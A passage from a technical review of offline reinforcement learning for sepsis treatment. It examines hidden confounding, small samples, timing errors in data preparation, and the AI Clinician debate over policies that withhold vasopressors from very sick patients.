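Scoring the policy on patients not used in training removes one source of overestimation, the reuse of the same lucky outcomes. This lowered the estimate from 0.61 to 0.32, but 0.32 still makes a harmful policy look as good as the clinicians, because the new patients' records also lack glucose. The range also covers nearly the whole scale from −1 to +1, so a team with one set of records could have obtained almost any answer.

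A team with one set of records might not have noticed how unreliable its estimate was. In their main analysis, Oberst and Sontag calculated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the same 1,000 patients. The 100 full repetitions gave wider intervals because they included variation from one group of patients to the next, which bootstrapping had missed.

### How much of the failure comes from the missing variables

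Oberst and Sontag deliberately set up the experiment to produce this failure. They gave the clinicians a nearly ideal policy and the algorithm few patients and incomplete records, and they expected the algorithm to do worse. *POPCORN* says the simulator was originally meant to create strong, known hidden confounding to illustrate how off-policy evaluation can fail. The experiment therefore shows that standard methods can rate a dangerous policy highly, but not how often this happens with hospital data.

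It also does not show that the missing variables were the main cause. Even with the full state, the learned policy scored −0.19, which is 0.50 below the clinicians. Since no variables were hidden in that version and the algorithm could have chosen the clinicians' policy, the shortfall must come from having too few patients.

The records were thin. A thousand patients with at most 20 steps each provide at most 20,000 decisions, while the full state has 1,440 × 8 = 11,520 combinations of state and treatment. Coverage was also very uneven, because the clinicians departed from their usual choice in only a random 5% of cases, or at most about 1,000 times, and there were about 10,000 possible departures. If a treatment appears once in some state and the patient happens to improve, the model gives it a 100% chance of success. Policy iteration selects treatments with such lucky results, which makes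 the model's estimate too high even when no variable is missing.

Riachi and colleagues interpret the rerun similarly. They note that with the full state, weighted importance sampling on new patients came closer to the truth, while the model-based estimate stayed too high, which they suggest is due to extrapolation errors. The term usually refers to overestimating the value of treatments that the records do not cover. Here the model treated those as fatal, so the errors more likely come from treatments that appear only a few times in the records.

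Deleting glucose and diabetes increased the shortfall from 0.50 to 0.58, but the harm from the missing variables may be much larger than 0.08. Deleting them also left the algorithm with a tenth as many states to learn about from the same number of patients, which should have reduced the damage from small samples and may have hidden part of the harm. Measuring each effect would require varying the number of patients as well, and Oberst and Sontag kept it at 1,000. They say it is difficult to tell how strong each factor is, and suggest building a simulator that could separate them.

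The evaluation errors indicate more clearly that the missing variables mattered. Deleting them raised the model-based estimate by 0.23 even though the policy's true score fell. On new patients, weighted importance sampling overestimated the policy by 0.59 with the variables deleted and by 0.15 with the full state. The full state was enough for this method's average estimate to correctly rank the policy below the clinicians, but individual estimates varied so much that many single runs would have given the wrong ranking.

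### Later studies that separate the causes

*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) most clearly separates the error caused by inaccurate records from the error caused by too little data, using a much simpler problem than sepsis. Its artificial system has three states and two actions, and the records show the wrong state 20% of the time. Bennett and Kallus fitted a model that treated the recorded state as the true one, then used it to evaluate three policies with between 200 and 10,000 recorded sequences. For two of the policies, the estimate stayed wrong even with 10,000 sequences. For the third, the bias happened to be very small. When they made the recorded state accurate, the same method converged on the right values.

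Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, avoided the small-sample problem by taking exact transition probabilities from the sepsis simulator instead of estimating them from patients. They averaged these over patients with and without diabetes to get the probabilities that a perfect model without the diabetes variable would contain. Ignoring the missing variable still gave inaccurate estimates of what another policy would have achieved for a given patient. The errors were much larger for patients with diabetes because 80% of the simulated patients do not have it, so the average mostly describes patients without diabetes.

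Lally and colleagues call diabetes a confounder, but they weight diabetic and non-diabetic patients by their shares of the population, so their average does not depend on whom the clinicians chose to treat. The errors therefore come more from lost information about diabetes than from biased selection. Their evidence also covers only ten recorded stays for each kind of patient, and they measured error against a deliberately cautious estimate, which accounts for some of the apparent optimism.

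Pace and colleagues instead varied how strongly the recorded treatment decisions depended on diabetes. They hid diabetes and left the simulated patients' responses to treatment unchanged. The uncertainty from confounding, which more data did not reduce, was highest for vasopressors. That fits the simulator's design, in which vasopressors are the only treatment whose effect depends on diabetes.

Another comparison used a setting with strong confounding, where the clinicians could be up to 46 times as likely to choose a treatment for one group as for the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, a policy that learned by trial and error inside the simulator scored 67.8. A standard offline method scored 31.1, less than the 38.5 from imitating the clinicians. A version of the offline method that avoided actions with high uncertainty from confounding scored 54.9 with the same data. So the records contained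 enough information for a much better policy, and a shortage of patients cannot explain the whole gap between 31.1 and 67.8. The improvement does not measure the effect of confounding exactly, because extra caution could help for other reasons.

In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) used the simulator to study another form of confounding, in which a hidden variable affects only the first antibiotic decision. Their simulated clinicians gave antibiotics to patients who were already more likely to improve, and withheld them from the others. This alone makes antibiotics look more effective in the records than they are.

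None of these experiments reproduces the original low-glucose case. Lally and colleagues hid diabetes but left glucose visible, as did Pace and colleagues. Bennett and Kallus did the same in their own sepsis experiment, but hid diabetes for only some patients. A policy that can use glucose readings can learn to continue treatment when they are low. The readings also help to identify who has diabetes. Kausik and colleagues considered glucose such an easy substitute for diabetes that they made their own test harder by removing glucose from the step that sorted patients into groups. Hiding diabetes alone is therefore a milder test than Oberst and Sontag's, and the harm it causes probably understates the harm when glucose is also missing.

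## Policies learned from real intensive-care records

In a simulator, researchers can restore a deleted variable and count the deaths under a new policy. They can do neither with hospital records, so they have to judge a learned policy by less direct evidence, such as what it recommends for a particular patient or whether an obviously bad policy scores just as well. Both kinds of evidence came up in a dispute over the AI Clinician.

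### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn what doses of fluid and vasopressor to give adults with sepsis. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, all at one teaching hospital in Boston, and described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 states. The possible treatments were the 25 dose combinations described earlier. The reward, given at the end of the record, was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

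The team counted transitions in 80% of the admissions and ran policy iteration on the resulting model. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could not choose a treatment that clinicians had rarely tried in that state. They repeated the procedure 500 times with different clusterings, scored each policy by weighted importance sampling on the other 20% of admissions, and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database of American hospitals.

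The team also excluded patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment. Those clinicians were no longer trying to prolong life, so the algorithm would have learned the wrong treatment policy from their decisions. The team inferred withdrawal when a patient had received a vasopressor, was off it when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours. They knew that at least one variable, the goal of care, was missing from the data, and they guessed its value. The rule misses patients who died two days later, or whose clinicians had agreed never to start a vasopressor.

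In the test hospitals, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. They gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy recommended them 30% of the time.

The value of 84.5 is hard to believe. Without discounting, it corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, half the 16.4% in the test hospitals. But the study discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so over a stay of 14 steps, about the average in MIMIC-III, 84.5 implies a mortality below 2%. The paper notes that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

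The other main result was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's. Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and Celi, had already shown that this kind of comparison can mislead. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose a learned policy recommended, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. Plots for a random-dose policy and a no-treatment policy had the same shape, and for vasopressors all three plots were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a large gap mostly indicates a sicker patient, whatever the policy recommends.

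### A patient with low blood pressure and no recommended treatment

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, wanted to see what the policy would do for individual patients. They did not yet have the original code, so they built their own version from the published description, with some changes:

| | AI Clinician | Version by Jeter and colleagues |
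|---|---|---|
| Data from MIMIC-III | 17,083 admissions | 5,366 patients |
| Treatment received | any or none | both fluids and vasopressors |
| Time step | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Mortality | 19% at 90 days | 40% |

This version also scored well, with a best estimated value of 40, which Jeter and colleagues translate into a mortality of about 30%. They then plotted its recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's MAP was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, and the policy recommended neither fluids nor a vasopressor.

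Jeter and colleagues blame the evaluation, the four-hour steps and the reward. They object that when a patient dies despite good care, the evaluation counts the death against the clinicians. That case gets almost no weight in the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently, so a policy can improve its score by disagreeing with clinicians about the hardest patients. This is a fair criticism of the score, but the AI Clinician used the score, calculated by importance sampling, only to choose among 500 policies. Policy iteration had already produced each policy from counted transitions. A tendency to withhold treatment from very sick patients is more likely to come from the counts, in which severe illness and heavy treatment occur together.

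The objection to four-hour steps is that blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one step. The record then shows normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the policy may learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. This is one of several time-alignment errors that can distort such a policy. This error cannot explain the untreated patient, though, because Jeter and colleagues used hourly steps.

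The reward depended only on survival, so the algorithm was not directly rewarded for keeping blood pressure up during treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend this choice in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They note that trials of different blood-pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments that improve a short-term measure can worsen survival. A reward for survival would also teach a policy to treat low pressure if treating it saves lives and the records show this correctly.

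The main reply to Jeter and colleagues is that they tested a different model on a fraction of the data. By keeping only patients who received both treatments, they also removed much of the information about when to start treatment. This is a good reply to any claim about the original system, because results from the rebuilt version don't show that the AI Clinician would have left the same patient untreated.

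Komorowski and colleagues also object that one "cherry-picked" patient proves nothing, because every model has outliers. One patient cannot show how often a policy fails, but this example shows that a policy with a high estimated value can leave low blood pressure untreated for hours.

They offer two pieces of evidence for the original model. In 513 of its 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, the recommended treatment was rarer, and a few unusual patients can have a large effect on the estimated value of a rare treatment. They also ran the clinicians' policy inside the model, and the simulated mortality came within 0.1 percentage points of the recorded figure. This match confirms that the model reproduces what happened under the clinicians, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if treatment changed. In the severity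 example, a model built from counts in the records would reproduce the clinicians' 31% mortality exactly and still treat a life-saving drug as harmful.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues point out that the patient's clinicians had tolerated a MAP of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor, which they call a very unusual decision. They write that external factors "most probably explain this peculiar profile" and suggest that the patient perhaps should not have been in the training data.

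An external factor here is a hidden variable, something the clinicians knew but the data omit. For example, the family and the clinicians might have agreed to limit treatment, or the patient's blood pressure might always have been low. If there was such a reason, withholding treatment may have been right for this patient, and the example is much weaker evidence against the policy. But an algorithm that learns from patients like this one will also recommend withholding treatment from others who have the same low pressure and no such reason. Excluding patients who had such a reason helps only if someone can identify them in the records.

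Neither side thought the AI Clinician was ready to treat patients. In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London had announced a plan to trial the system in UK hospitals, and the reply calls prospective testing necessary before clinical use. Other researchers later audited the safety of the system's recommendations.

### Why a policy of giving no drugs scores well

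Jeter and colleagues also pointed out that, in the original paper's results, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models.

Komorowski and colleagues accept the observation and give the same explanation that Gottesman and colleagues gave for theirs, which is that the score reflects only the healthiest patients, who needed no drugs. They argue that the AI Clinician cannot have benefited from the same bias because it recommends vasopressors more often than the clinicians used them.

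The explanation is convincing, but the conclusion about the AI Clinician does not follow from it. Any policy's score can come from a small, unusual group of patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations, even if the policy recommends more vasopressor. Ruling this out would require knowing how many patients carried most of the weight in the score and how sick they were, and the reply reports neither.

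A later study produced a similar result without importance sampling. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, learned a policy from 21,189 intensive-care stays and calculated policy values directly from the learned value of each treatment in each state. The value of the clinicians' policy did not differ significantly from that of a policy of no vasopressors and at most 100 mL of fluid every four hours.

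This ranking likely arises because the model attributes the good outcomes of the milder cases in each state to minimal treatment, then predicts those outcomes for the severe cases too. The selection of healthy patients by importance sampling cannot explain it, so a team that switches from importance sampling to a model may get the same absurd ranking for a different reason.

Policy rankings are generally unstable. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of the field, describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The learned policies' performance varied greatly with the evaluation metric and with how states and rewards were defined. In some set-ups, random treatment scored higher than the learned policies.

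### Undertreatment of the sickest patients

On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave, but an average can hide what happens to the sickest patients. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues trained a neural network on 17,898 patients to estimate the value of each treatment directly from the measurements, without first sorting patients into clusters. They looked at the sickest patients separately by dividing the results by SOFA score, which rises with the severity of organ failure.

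At scores up to 15, the policy's decisions resembled the physicians' and it used vasopressors sparingly. Above 15, its decisions differed from theirs, and patients whose doses matched the policy's no longer had the lowest mortality. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such patients and suggest not relying on the policy for them. Their 48 variables included glucose, so the policy could take it into account, unlike the simulated one. They acknowledge that factors outside the 48 could still confound the results.

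In patients from the same source, Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies gave minimal treatment at very high SOFA scores, where the data included no untreated patients for comparison.

The same researchers also produced a policy that overtreated patients, so undertreatment is not a fixed tendency of these methods. When the algorithm could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, it did so noticeably more often than clinicians. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only care it could provide. The overuse disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

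Liu and colleagues found a bias against aggressive treatment that can arise even when clinicians have tried every option. This is the severity problem from the theory section, except that here the information about severity may be in the records and still be lost, because sorting patients into a few hundred states can group severe cases with mild ones.

They checked for this in the 15 states with the most septic shock by comparing the vasopressor doses of patients with and without shock within each state. If the state contained everything that mattered to the clinicians, the two groups should have received similar doses. With ordinary clustering, the median doses were far apart, so the clinicians were evidently using information missing from the states.

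To reduce the problem, Liu and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis before clustering. This method finds the weighted combinations of measurements that correlate most strongly with treatment, clinical condition and survival, so clinically important differences have more influence on how patients are grouped. They also added the previous 12 hours of treatment to the state. With the new states, patients with and without shock received much more similar doses.

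This is a partial remedy. Liu and colleagues used a definition of septic shock that requires a patient to have received vasopressors, so some difference in doses is built into the comparison. They also compared the two sets of states, not the policies learned from them, so their results don't show how much undertreatment the new states prevent. They acknowledge that the states still mix different kinds of patients. Reweighting recorded measurements also cannot recover variables missing from the records.

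Even with the improved states, the policy recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than clinicians gave them. It also rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' decisions as inferior, with 99% confidence. That confidence comes from resampling the same patients, which Liu and colleagues note cannot detect bias in the data.

The reward can also encourage undertreatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the cardiovascular part of the SOFA score depends on the vasopressor dose. In the standard score, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets one point, and the same patient on a high dose of noradrenaline gets four. An algorithm rewarded for lowering SOFA can therefore score higher by withholding the drug, whatever happens to the patient. The effect was probably small for Raghu and colleagues, who subtracted 0.125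 for each additional SOFA point and 15 for a death. It could be larger where changes in SOFA provide most of the reward.

### Do current policies still undertreat the sickest?

Recent studies have changed the algorithms more than the data. For example, *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the AI Clinician's data preparation, using 25 dose combinations and similarly excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn. Zhao (2026) describes much the same core problem as critics did in 2019, which is that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the records only partly capture.

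At least one recent type of model still reduces treatment when it should probably increase it. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) used MIMIC-III to train a Decision Transformer, a neural network that predicts the next dose from earlier measurements, earlier doses and a target for future reward. They compared it with their own model, which has no access to earlier doses. The Decision Transformer was better by the usual measures, reproducing the clinicians' doses more accurately and having a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 against 63.4).

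Ren and Liao then changed one measurement at a time. For lactate, they set each test patient's value to 15 levels in turn, from low to very high, and left everything else as recorded. Blood lactate rises when tissues receive too little oxygen, and guidelines recommend using it to guide resuscitation. As lactate rose, the Decision Transformer's treatment intensity, a combined measure of fluids and vasopressor, fell by about 15% before partly recovering at the highest levels. In their own model, treatment intensity rose steadily, by about 10%.

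They attribute the fall to comfort care. Patients with very high lactate are often dying, and clinicians may reduce treatment because they have stopped trying to prolong life. The records contain no label for that decision. A model given earlier doses can detect when clinicians start to withdraw treatment and continue the withdrawal. Learning from the clinicians' earlier decisions creates the same hazard in the glucose example.

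The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. The two models differ in how they learn as well as in their access to earlier doses, and without labels for comfort care nobody can check whether those patients caused the fall. Ren and Liao say they followed the AI Clinician's data preparation, but not whether they also excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn. Changing lactate alone can also create combinations of measurements that no real patient would have.

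Another test compared lowering blood pressure alone with lowering it while raising heart rate and lactate. The combination suggests more severe shock, but the Decision Transformer's vasopressor response was nearly the same in both cases. On patients from MIMIC-IV, a later database, the model recommended lower doses in the more severe case. This is weak evidence that the fault is general, because both databases come from the same Boston hospital and overlap in time.

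Other policies behave more sensibly on simpler checks. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a thesis, compares one method that imitates clinicians with two that limit how much a policy can gain from treatments poorly supported by the data. All three gave more vasopressor at lower MAP and less at higher MAP. Their estimated values varied so widely that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the doses were more informative than the value estimates. Responding correctly to MAP is still a modest requirement, because a policy can do so on average and fail patients whose severity appears in other variables or isn't recorded at all.

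Researchers have no common test for undertreatment. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) measures whether a policy increases treatment as a patient deteriorates, which it calls the "Appropriate Intensification Rate", and also places a safety limit on lactate. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimates a policy's advantage over clinicians separately for cases of different complexity. Separate estimates can reveal a failure that is hidden in the overall average, but each subgroup contains fewer patients, and the estimates still depend on the recorded variables.

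Some newer designs keep the policy close to treatments that clinicians use. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model trained on clinicians' decisions proposes likely doses, and a separate model chooses the one with the highest estimated long-term value. This should prevent a policy from withholding treatment where hardly any clinician would. It offers less protection when clinicians often withhold treatment for a reason missing from the data, because withholding will then be among the proposals and may look successful.

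Asking a narrower question can also help. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of a study on when to start the drug vasopressin, reports that the study included only patients with septic shock who were already receiving noradrenaline, and did not try to adjust the dose. Everyone in the comparison was therefore sick enough to need a vasopressor. This excludes the healthy untreated patients who made the zero-drug policy look good, although severity can still vary widely within the group.

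Treatment policies still need an independent test, even with better models of patients. *EHR-MPC* (2026) plans treatment inside a learned simulation of the patient and evaluates the resulting policy both in that simulation and by importance sampling. Both methods have the weaknesses described earlier, so a policy that proposes something new remains hard to evaluate.

### What retrospective records cannot settle

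Even a very large set of records may contain little information about the effects of different doses. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested this with 33,779 patients and about two million hourly steps from two databases. They trained neural networks to predict how a patient's severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Only some of the networks were given data on the treatments used during that period.

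Giving the networks information about treatments barely improved their predictions. Their errors also changed little when the researchers set every dose to zero or replaced the doses with those of other patients. A separate network predicted clinicians' doses rather poorly from the patients' measurements, so doses did vary among patients with similar measurements, but this variation had little measurable connection with what happened next.

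Park and colleagues suggest that unobserved patient variables or chance may account for more of the differences in outcome. They also say that their networks may have used the treatment data poorly, or that clinicians may choose among doses with similar effects. Any of these would be a problem for learning a policy. If the recorded effect of a dose is close to zero, a small bias from hidden severity can change which dose looks best.

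The records also cannot show whether the policy or the clinicians are right when they disagree. The AI Clinician tends to recommend less fluid than clinicians gave. This might be a result of confounding, since sicker patients receive more fluid and die more often. It might also be correct, and Komorowski and colleagues cite a small randomised trial whose results pointed towards a benefit from restricting fluids. Under either explanation, patients who received more fluid than the policy recommended would die more often.

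Researchers can specify how much hidden confounding they suspect in the records, but this does not identify the missing variables. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) uses the MIMIC-III sepsis data to test a method that allows for hidden confounding. According to the paper, the assumption of no hidden confounding is "likely violated" in these data because clinicians probably used information missing from the database.

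For the patient whose MAP stayed near 50 mmHg, the database contains the pressures, the doses and the outcome, but not the clinicians' reason for accepting such a low pressure. That reason might be in a note in the full chart. Whether more vasopressor helps patients in that condition is a separate question that would take a trial to answer convincingly.

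## Data-preparation errors that produce the same symptoms

A policy can learn to withhold treatment at low blood pressure even when the records contain every relevant variable. Hospital staff take measurements and change treatments at irregular times, but most learning algorithms expect time steps of equal length, so researchers have to choose how long each step lasts and which measurements to pair with which treatment. A bad choice of either can produce the same unsafe rule as hidden confounding.

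### When the state contains the treatment's effect

A common method averages the measurements in a window and pairs the average with the treatment given in the same window. Suppose a hypothetical patient has hourly MAP readings of 66, 50, 72 and 76 mmHg. A clinician starts a vasopressor just after the reading of 50, and the pressure recovers. The average MAP over the four-hour window is 66, so the clinician appears to have given a vasopressor to a patient whose pressure was on target.

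This error is called temporal misalignment. The state should describe the patient at the moment of the decision, but two of these four readings came later and reflect the drug's effect.

Misalignment can also produce a policy that withholds vasopressors when blood pressure is low. Suppose MAP falls below 65 mmHg in 1,000 patients at the start of a window. Clinicians immediately give 800 of them a vasopressor. The other 200 do not receive one for a reason unrelated to their condition, such as a late pharmacy delivery, so there is no hidden confounding.

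| Treatment and response | Average MAP in the record | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, pressure recovers | normal | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Drug, pressure stays low | low | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| No drug, pressure stays low | low | 200 | 80 (40%) |

The vasopressor works well, since 16% of treated patients died, compared with 40% of untreated patients. But the 600 patients who responded to it have a normal average pressure, so they are no longer in the low-pressure state in the data. Among the 400 who remain in that state, mortality is 50% with the drug and 40% without it, so the algorithm learns to withhold it. If all 1,000 patients went untreated, 400 would die, compared with about 160 if all were treated.

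The remedy is to build the state only from measurements taken before the treatment. The simplest way is to shift the data by one step, pairing each window's measurements with the next window's treatment. If the fall in pressure came before the window boundary, all 1,000 patients would then be in the low-pressure state, and the algorithm would correctly compare 16% with 40%.

Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo studied this error in *Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. They estimate that it affects about 80% of the literature, and report wrong recommendations in nearly half of patient states. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), which tests a new algorithm on sepsis records, still takes the state and the treatment from the same time window.

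### What a one-step shift can get wrong

The shift creates a different error when a clinician reacts quickly. In the patient whose MAP fell to 50, the fall and the vasopressor occur in the same four-hour window. The shift pairs the drug with the previous window's pressure, which may have been normal, and moves the reading of 50 into the next state. The fall then looks like a result of the drug.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens in real records. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, they found every case in which a clinician raised the insulin after a high glucose reading, or lowered or stopped it after a low one. Even with the one-step shift, more than 70% of these pairs of readings and responses appeared in the wrong order because both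 fell in the same window.

The figure is high because the responses came quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. If window boundaries fall at random, a boundary separates a reading from a response 14 minutes later in 23% of cases with hourly windows (14/60), but in only 6% with four-hour windows (14/240). Shorter windows therefore help, but an hour is still much longer than the typical delay.

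Averaging also hid many of the abnormal glucose readings. For example, readings of 50 and 150 mg/dL in one window average 100, which is normal. A state can therefore include glucose without showing that it was dangerously low, which is still state aliasing.

Averaging also causes confounding if it removes readings that clinicians reacted to. Schulam and Saria (2018) demonstrated this in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, using an artificial system in which an action was more likely after low readings. They kept the exact time of every action and averaged only the readings. All the models were accurate when actions did not depend on the readings, but when actions depended strongly on recent readings, models built on the widest averaging windows estimated that the action had the opposite of its true effect. A model that used the original measurement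 times was accurate in both cases, so the raw data contained enough information to estimate the effect correctly.

### Simulated patients and misleading scores

Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, which US regulators accept in place of animal studies, to test how much harm a badly prepared dataset does to patients. A trained program acted as the clinician, adjusting each patient's insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The team prepared the program's records in several ways, trained three algorithms on each version, and tried the resulting policies on virtual patients who were not in the training data.

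With the original decision times, the two algorithms that learn from rewards clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour averages, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times. An earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), used a grid game where a program has to reach a goal without touching lava. Again, only policies trained on the original timing beat the program that had generated the data.

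Frost and colleagues propose three mechanisms. In one, averaging creates records of events that never happened, such as a gradual rise in insulin where the real dose jumped and fell. They call these records "counterfactual trajectories", a term that usually means a model's estimate of what would have happened under a different treatment.

Data preparation can also misrepresent the time between decisions. In one version of the data, the team split each decision into separate 10-minute decisions. A policy trained on this version may choose a high insulin rate because the training data lets it change the rate 10 minutes later. If the next decision comes two hours later, the patient gets too much insulin.

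Finally, errors can accumulate. Splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions gives the policy twelve chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can make the patient's condition less like any in the training data.

Fitted Q-evaluation, the standard off-policy method, did not detect the damage from averaging. It predicted improvements of 1.5 to 3 times for policies that only matched the clinician or did worse. The evaluation used the same averaged records as the training, so it repeated their errors. Its estimates were reasonably accurate for the 10-minute version, which contains no averages. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data to regular intervals and 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation.

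The 60% figure probably overstates the harm from averaging alone. The policies were trained on four-hour averages but made decisions in the simulator every 10 minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, and some of the loss may come from that mismatch. The simulated clinician also acted at random times, while real clinicians tend to act when a patient deteriorates.

### Do shorter steps produce better sepsis policies?

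Four-hour time steps are still common in sepsis research, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* uses them. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. It applied the one-step shift at every step size, so same-window pairing cannot explain the differences between the resulting policies.

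They also evaluated every policy on test data prepared with each of the four step lengths, so that all the policies were compared on the same data. The table shows the results of their more stable learning method on hourly test data. The score is the estimated percentage of patients who survive, and the clinicians' score was 94.1.

| Step used in training | Estimated score | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
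|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 to 97.9 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.1 to 98.0 | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.0 to 99.4 | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.6 to 96.4 | 50 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour policies performed best overall, taking stability into account. The evidence for this is weak. All four intervals overlap, and the four-hour policy scored highest, although its score rests on the equivalent of only 26 patients. On four-hour test data, the four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. With their other learning method, the ranking changed from test to test.

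Shorter steps also make a policy harder to evaluate. Importance sampling multiplies one ratio per step, so an 80-hour stay has 80 ratios with hourly steps and 10 with eight-hour steps. With more ratios, fewer patients keep much weight in the estimate. For the policies in the table, the effective sample size was at most 50 on hourly data and above 300 on eight-hour data. A team that shortens the step to avoid averaging errors may therefore not be able to tell from the score whether the policy improved.

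Keeping the right summary of the raw data can work better than shortening the time step. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, used minute-by-minute step counts from HeartSteps, a study of prompts that encourage physical activity. They grouped the counts into longer intervals and checked whether they could still tell if a person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes, a threshold used in a later HeartSteps design. The answer was unclear at 6 to 7% of the 6,590 time points with five-minute groups, and at 33 to 51% with 30-minute groups, depending on where the 30-minute groups began. Adding the 40-minute total to the grouped data resolved every case.

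For sepsis, the equivalent might be to record the lowest MAP in each window and the last MAP before each dose, as well as the average. The existing time-stamped readings are enough to calculate both.

### How to tell the causes apart

When researchers change one part of the data preparation and retrain the policy, the result should depend on which fault is present. The table gives the expected effect of each change on a policy that wrongly withholds treatment.

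| Cause | Use only measurements from before the treatment | Shorten the step | Add a variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state contains the treatment's effect | The error disappears | The error may shrink | Little change |
| Averaging hides a brief danger | Little change if the state is still an average | The error shrinks | The error shrinks if the variable is a summary such as the lowest MAP |
| A variable is missing from the data | Little change | Little change | The error shrinks if it is the right variable |

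Timing corrections should come first because they need only the original time stamps. The best correction uses the readings available at each actual decision, since shifting the data by a whole window can reverse cause and effect. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions and using a semi-Markov decision process, which allows the time between decisions to vary.

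Researchers should compare what the policies recommend, because a score calculated from badly prepared records can hide the fault. They can list every moment in the raw data when MAP was below 65 and the patient was not yet on a vasopressor, then count how often each policy would withhold treatment. They should also train each version several times, because Gottesman and colleagues found that a new random starting point can change most of a policy's choices. A difference between two single runs may therefore come only from their starting points.

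Adding a variable can fix the policy even when hidden confounding was not the cause. The lowest MAP in the window, for example, restores information that the hospital recorded but averaging removed. If the added variable is a glucose measurement that was never in the dataset, some or all of the improvement may come from ending state aliasing.

Oberst and Sontag's simulated ward has neither timing problem, because the simulator records each state before the treatment and averages nothing. Only restoring the glucose and diabetes variables could help, and even that did not bring the learned policy up to the clinicians' level, because the records covered too few patients. An error that remains after every change in the table may therefore come from a small sample, a badly chosen reward or a variable that nobody recorded.

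The patient whom Jeter and colleagues described is harder to classify. Either timing error could have contributed, because a vasopressor can raise blood pressure within minutes. If the policy still withheld treatment after the timing was corrected, the next step would be to check the patient's chart for why the clinicians tolerated a MAP of 50.

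## Reviewing individual patients: counterfactual replay and chart inspection

A patient's chart can explain a decision that looks wrong in the data, but nobody can read 20,000 charts. Researchers have proposed two methods for picking out patients for whom the model's predictions are surprising enough that an expert should check them. Counterfactual replay takes a recorded stay and calculates how it would have gone under the learned policy. Trajectory inspection runs new simulations from a recorded patient's condition and compares them with the medical notes.

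### What a replay needs

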